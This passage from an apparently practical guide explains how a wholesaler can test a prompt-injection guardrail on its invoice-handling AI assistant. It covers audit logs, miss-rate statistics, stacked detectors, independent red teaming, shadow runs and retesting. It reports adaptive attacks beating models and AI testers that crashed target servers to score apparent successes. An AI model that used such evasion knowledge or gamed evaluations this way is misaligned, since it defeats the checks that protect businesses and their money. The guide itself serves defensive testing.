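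| 09:10 | The tester stops the detector and sends another | "Hold", with the outage as the reason |
| 09:15 | The assistant proposes paying an unknown account | The account, the refusal and the rule that caused it |
| 09:20 | The manager rejects the invoice held at 09:05 | Name, decision and reason |
| 09:25 | The tester tries to delete the 09:15 entry from the agent's account | The refused attempt, and the original entry unchanged |

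The tester compares the log with the script and with the records of the dummy mail server and bank. Even one missing entry is a failure, because losses may not be random. For example, a log that drops entries only when the detector is down would lose the evidence an investigator most needs. The tester should therefore repeat the script during each injected fault and under heavy load.

A complete log may still be impossible to follow. To check, the wholesaler should give only the log to somebody who hasn't seen the script and ask them to work out what happened, including which invoice led to the proposed payment and why that payment did not go ahead. If that takes a day, the wholesaler should improve the log before it has a real incident to investigate.

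### How far a clean result reaches

Suppose the detector catches all 300 planted attacks. The true miss rate could still be nearly 1%. If a detector misses 1% of attacks, its chance of catching 300 in a row is

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If the detector catches all 300 test cases, its true miss rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one miss. When there are no misses, dividing three by the number of trials gives this upper limit approximately. Thirty trials without a miss only put the rate below about 10%, and getting it below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the detector catches 270 of the 300, the minimum to pass, its true detection rate is probably between 86% and 93%.

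This calculation requires independent trials. If the tester wrote 300 attacks by rewording ten ideas 30 times each, and the detector treats all versions of an idea alike, the test amounts to ten trials. Even if the detector caught all 300 attacks, its miss rate could then be as high as 26%. NIST's AI 800-3, published in February, describes statistical models that in many cases measure the uncertainty in such results more precisely, and models of this type can account for related items.

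The same caution applies to much larger tests. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an output filter in ordinary application code leaked no secrets in 15,000 attacks, while every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. If the attacks were independent, the filter's leak rate would be below 0.02%. But an AI attacker based each attack on the results of earlier ones, so that limit is less certain. The comparison is still good evidence for putting the final check outside the model.

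Reading a random sample of real email can't replace testing with planted attacks. If a buyer reads 300 emails that the detector passed and finds nothing wrong, up to 1% of passed emails could still be malicious. That would be 120 malicious emails a month, but the wholesaler expects about one.

### Repeated attempts and stacked layers

A small miss rate gives a persistent attacker good odds. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 14 succeeds is

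1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.512, or about 51%

Attempts are rarely independent. If a guardrail with a 5% miss rate always misses the same 5% of wordings and always blocks the rest, someone who sends one wording 14 times still has only a 5% chance of success. CAISI's experiment suggests a similar pattern. When its testers repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some were evidently much harder than others. An attacker who learns from each refusal, however, can succeed more often than if the attempts were independent.

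Stacking several checks has a cost in false alarms. If five independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items and any one of them can block an item, the share blocked is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or about 9.6%

If all five checks always flagged the same harmless items, only 2% of harmless items would be flagged. That overlap would reduce false alarms, but a similar overlap in missed attacks would remove most of the benefit of having five checks. Five independent checks that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss about three in ten million, but if they all missed the same attacks, they would still miss 5%.

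Real layers probably fall between these extremes, because developers train many detectors on similar examples and build them from similar models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Some families of attack worked across models, and those that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to beat the weaker ones. The competition tested agents rather than stacks of detectors, but its results are a good reason not to multiply the layers' miss rates. The wholesaler should run all the layers on the same 300 attacks and count how many get past every one. A fixed rule on bank accounts adds more protection than a fifth detector would, because it doesn't depend on an attack's wording.

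### Testers who know the defence

After the fixed tests, somebody should try to beat the guardrail with full knowledge of how it works. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* defines AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party. Independence is useful because people who build a guardrail tend to test the attacks they had in mind while building it. In their October practices, NIST and its partner agencies also recommend working with independent outside evaluators. A small company might hire a tester for a few days and give them the policy, the thresholds and the detector's scores.

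CAISI's work with the UK AI Security Institute shows how much new attacks can change a result. The testers developed attacks using some of AgentDojo's office tasks, then measured their success on others they had set aside. Against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the best new one 81%. The model is old, but the method is still sound, because testing on separate tasks rules out the possibility that the attacks only exploited quirks of a few examples.

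The wholesaler should agree in advance on how long the testers have and what counts as harm. The report should give the number of attempts before the first success and state whether the later limits held. The system can still pass the evaluation if the detector eventually fails, but not if even one payment reaches an unapproved account. When the developers fix a weakness, the testers need new attacks for the next round, because the developers have already used the old ones for tuning.

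AI systems can do much of this testing, but they need close supervision. The October practices recommend testing with both people and AI systems, and using AI testers only where actions outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. An AI tester can also score well without doing what the test intended. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes agents that crashed a target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness, which accounted for at least 4.8% of apparent successes on one benchmark. The paper recommends reading the transcripts and closing such loopholes. In a guardrail test, though, crashing the detector is itself a finding, and the tester should check whether the pipeline then failed closed.

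### Shadow running before enforcement

In a shadow run, the guardrail examines live traffic and records what it would have done, but blocks nothing. At 400 emails a day, a four-week run gives the wholesaler 11,200 decisions on real emails. Staff can review everything the detector would have held, measure its slowest response times and count how often it gives no verdict. They may also find that it flags every standard invoice from one large supplier.

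A shadow run is a weak test of detection, because the wholesaler expects only about one real attack in that time. It also doesn't test whether a "hold" verdict stops anything. The new guardrail doesn't protect the pipeline during the run, so the assistant should only draft replies and should not be able to send messages, make payments or change records.

Enforcement can then begin with one entry point, such as attachments from new suppliers, and expand as the results allow. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends increasing an agent's access in phases and reducing it after failures. Each log entry should record whether the guardrail was enforcing its verdict. Otherwise, a guardrail accidentally left in trial mode could look like working protection for months.

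### Retesting after a change

A test result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test. A change that stops more attacks can also raise false alarms enough to make a guardrail unusable. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports what happened when a detector was retrained on attacks that had evaded it. The share of attacks that compromised one web agent fell from 91.5% to zero, but the false alarm rate rose from 1.1% to 38.9%. With a second agent, the false alarm rate rose to 76.7%. A team that repeated only the attack test would have missed these increases.

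| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The assistant's model or its version | All four tests |
| The assistant's prompt | The harm test |
| A tool or permission | The harm, fault and log tests, including every new route for data or money |
| The detector, its threshold or a judge's prompt | All four tests, with harmless documents as well as attacks |
| A parser or a new source of documents | The detection and log tests |
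| Nothing that the wholesaler knows of | A small fixed set every week, in case a vendor has updated a hosted service |

The comparison should cover individual documents as well as totals. If the old version caught 270 attacks and the new one catches 272, the new version may catch 17 that the old one missed and miss 15 that the old one caught. Someone should read those 15, because they might include every attack hidden in a delivery remark.

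The weekly set will gradually become less useful as developers tune the system to pass it. The wholesaler can still use it to spot sudden changes, and can add new documents and attacks before each full test. The next set should include any real attack that got through and the invoice that scored 0.41.
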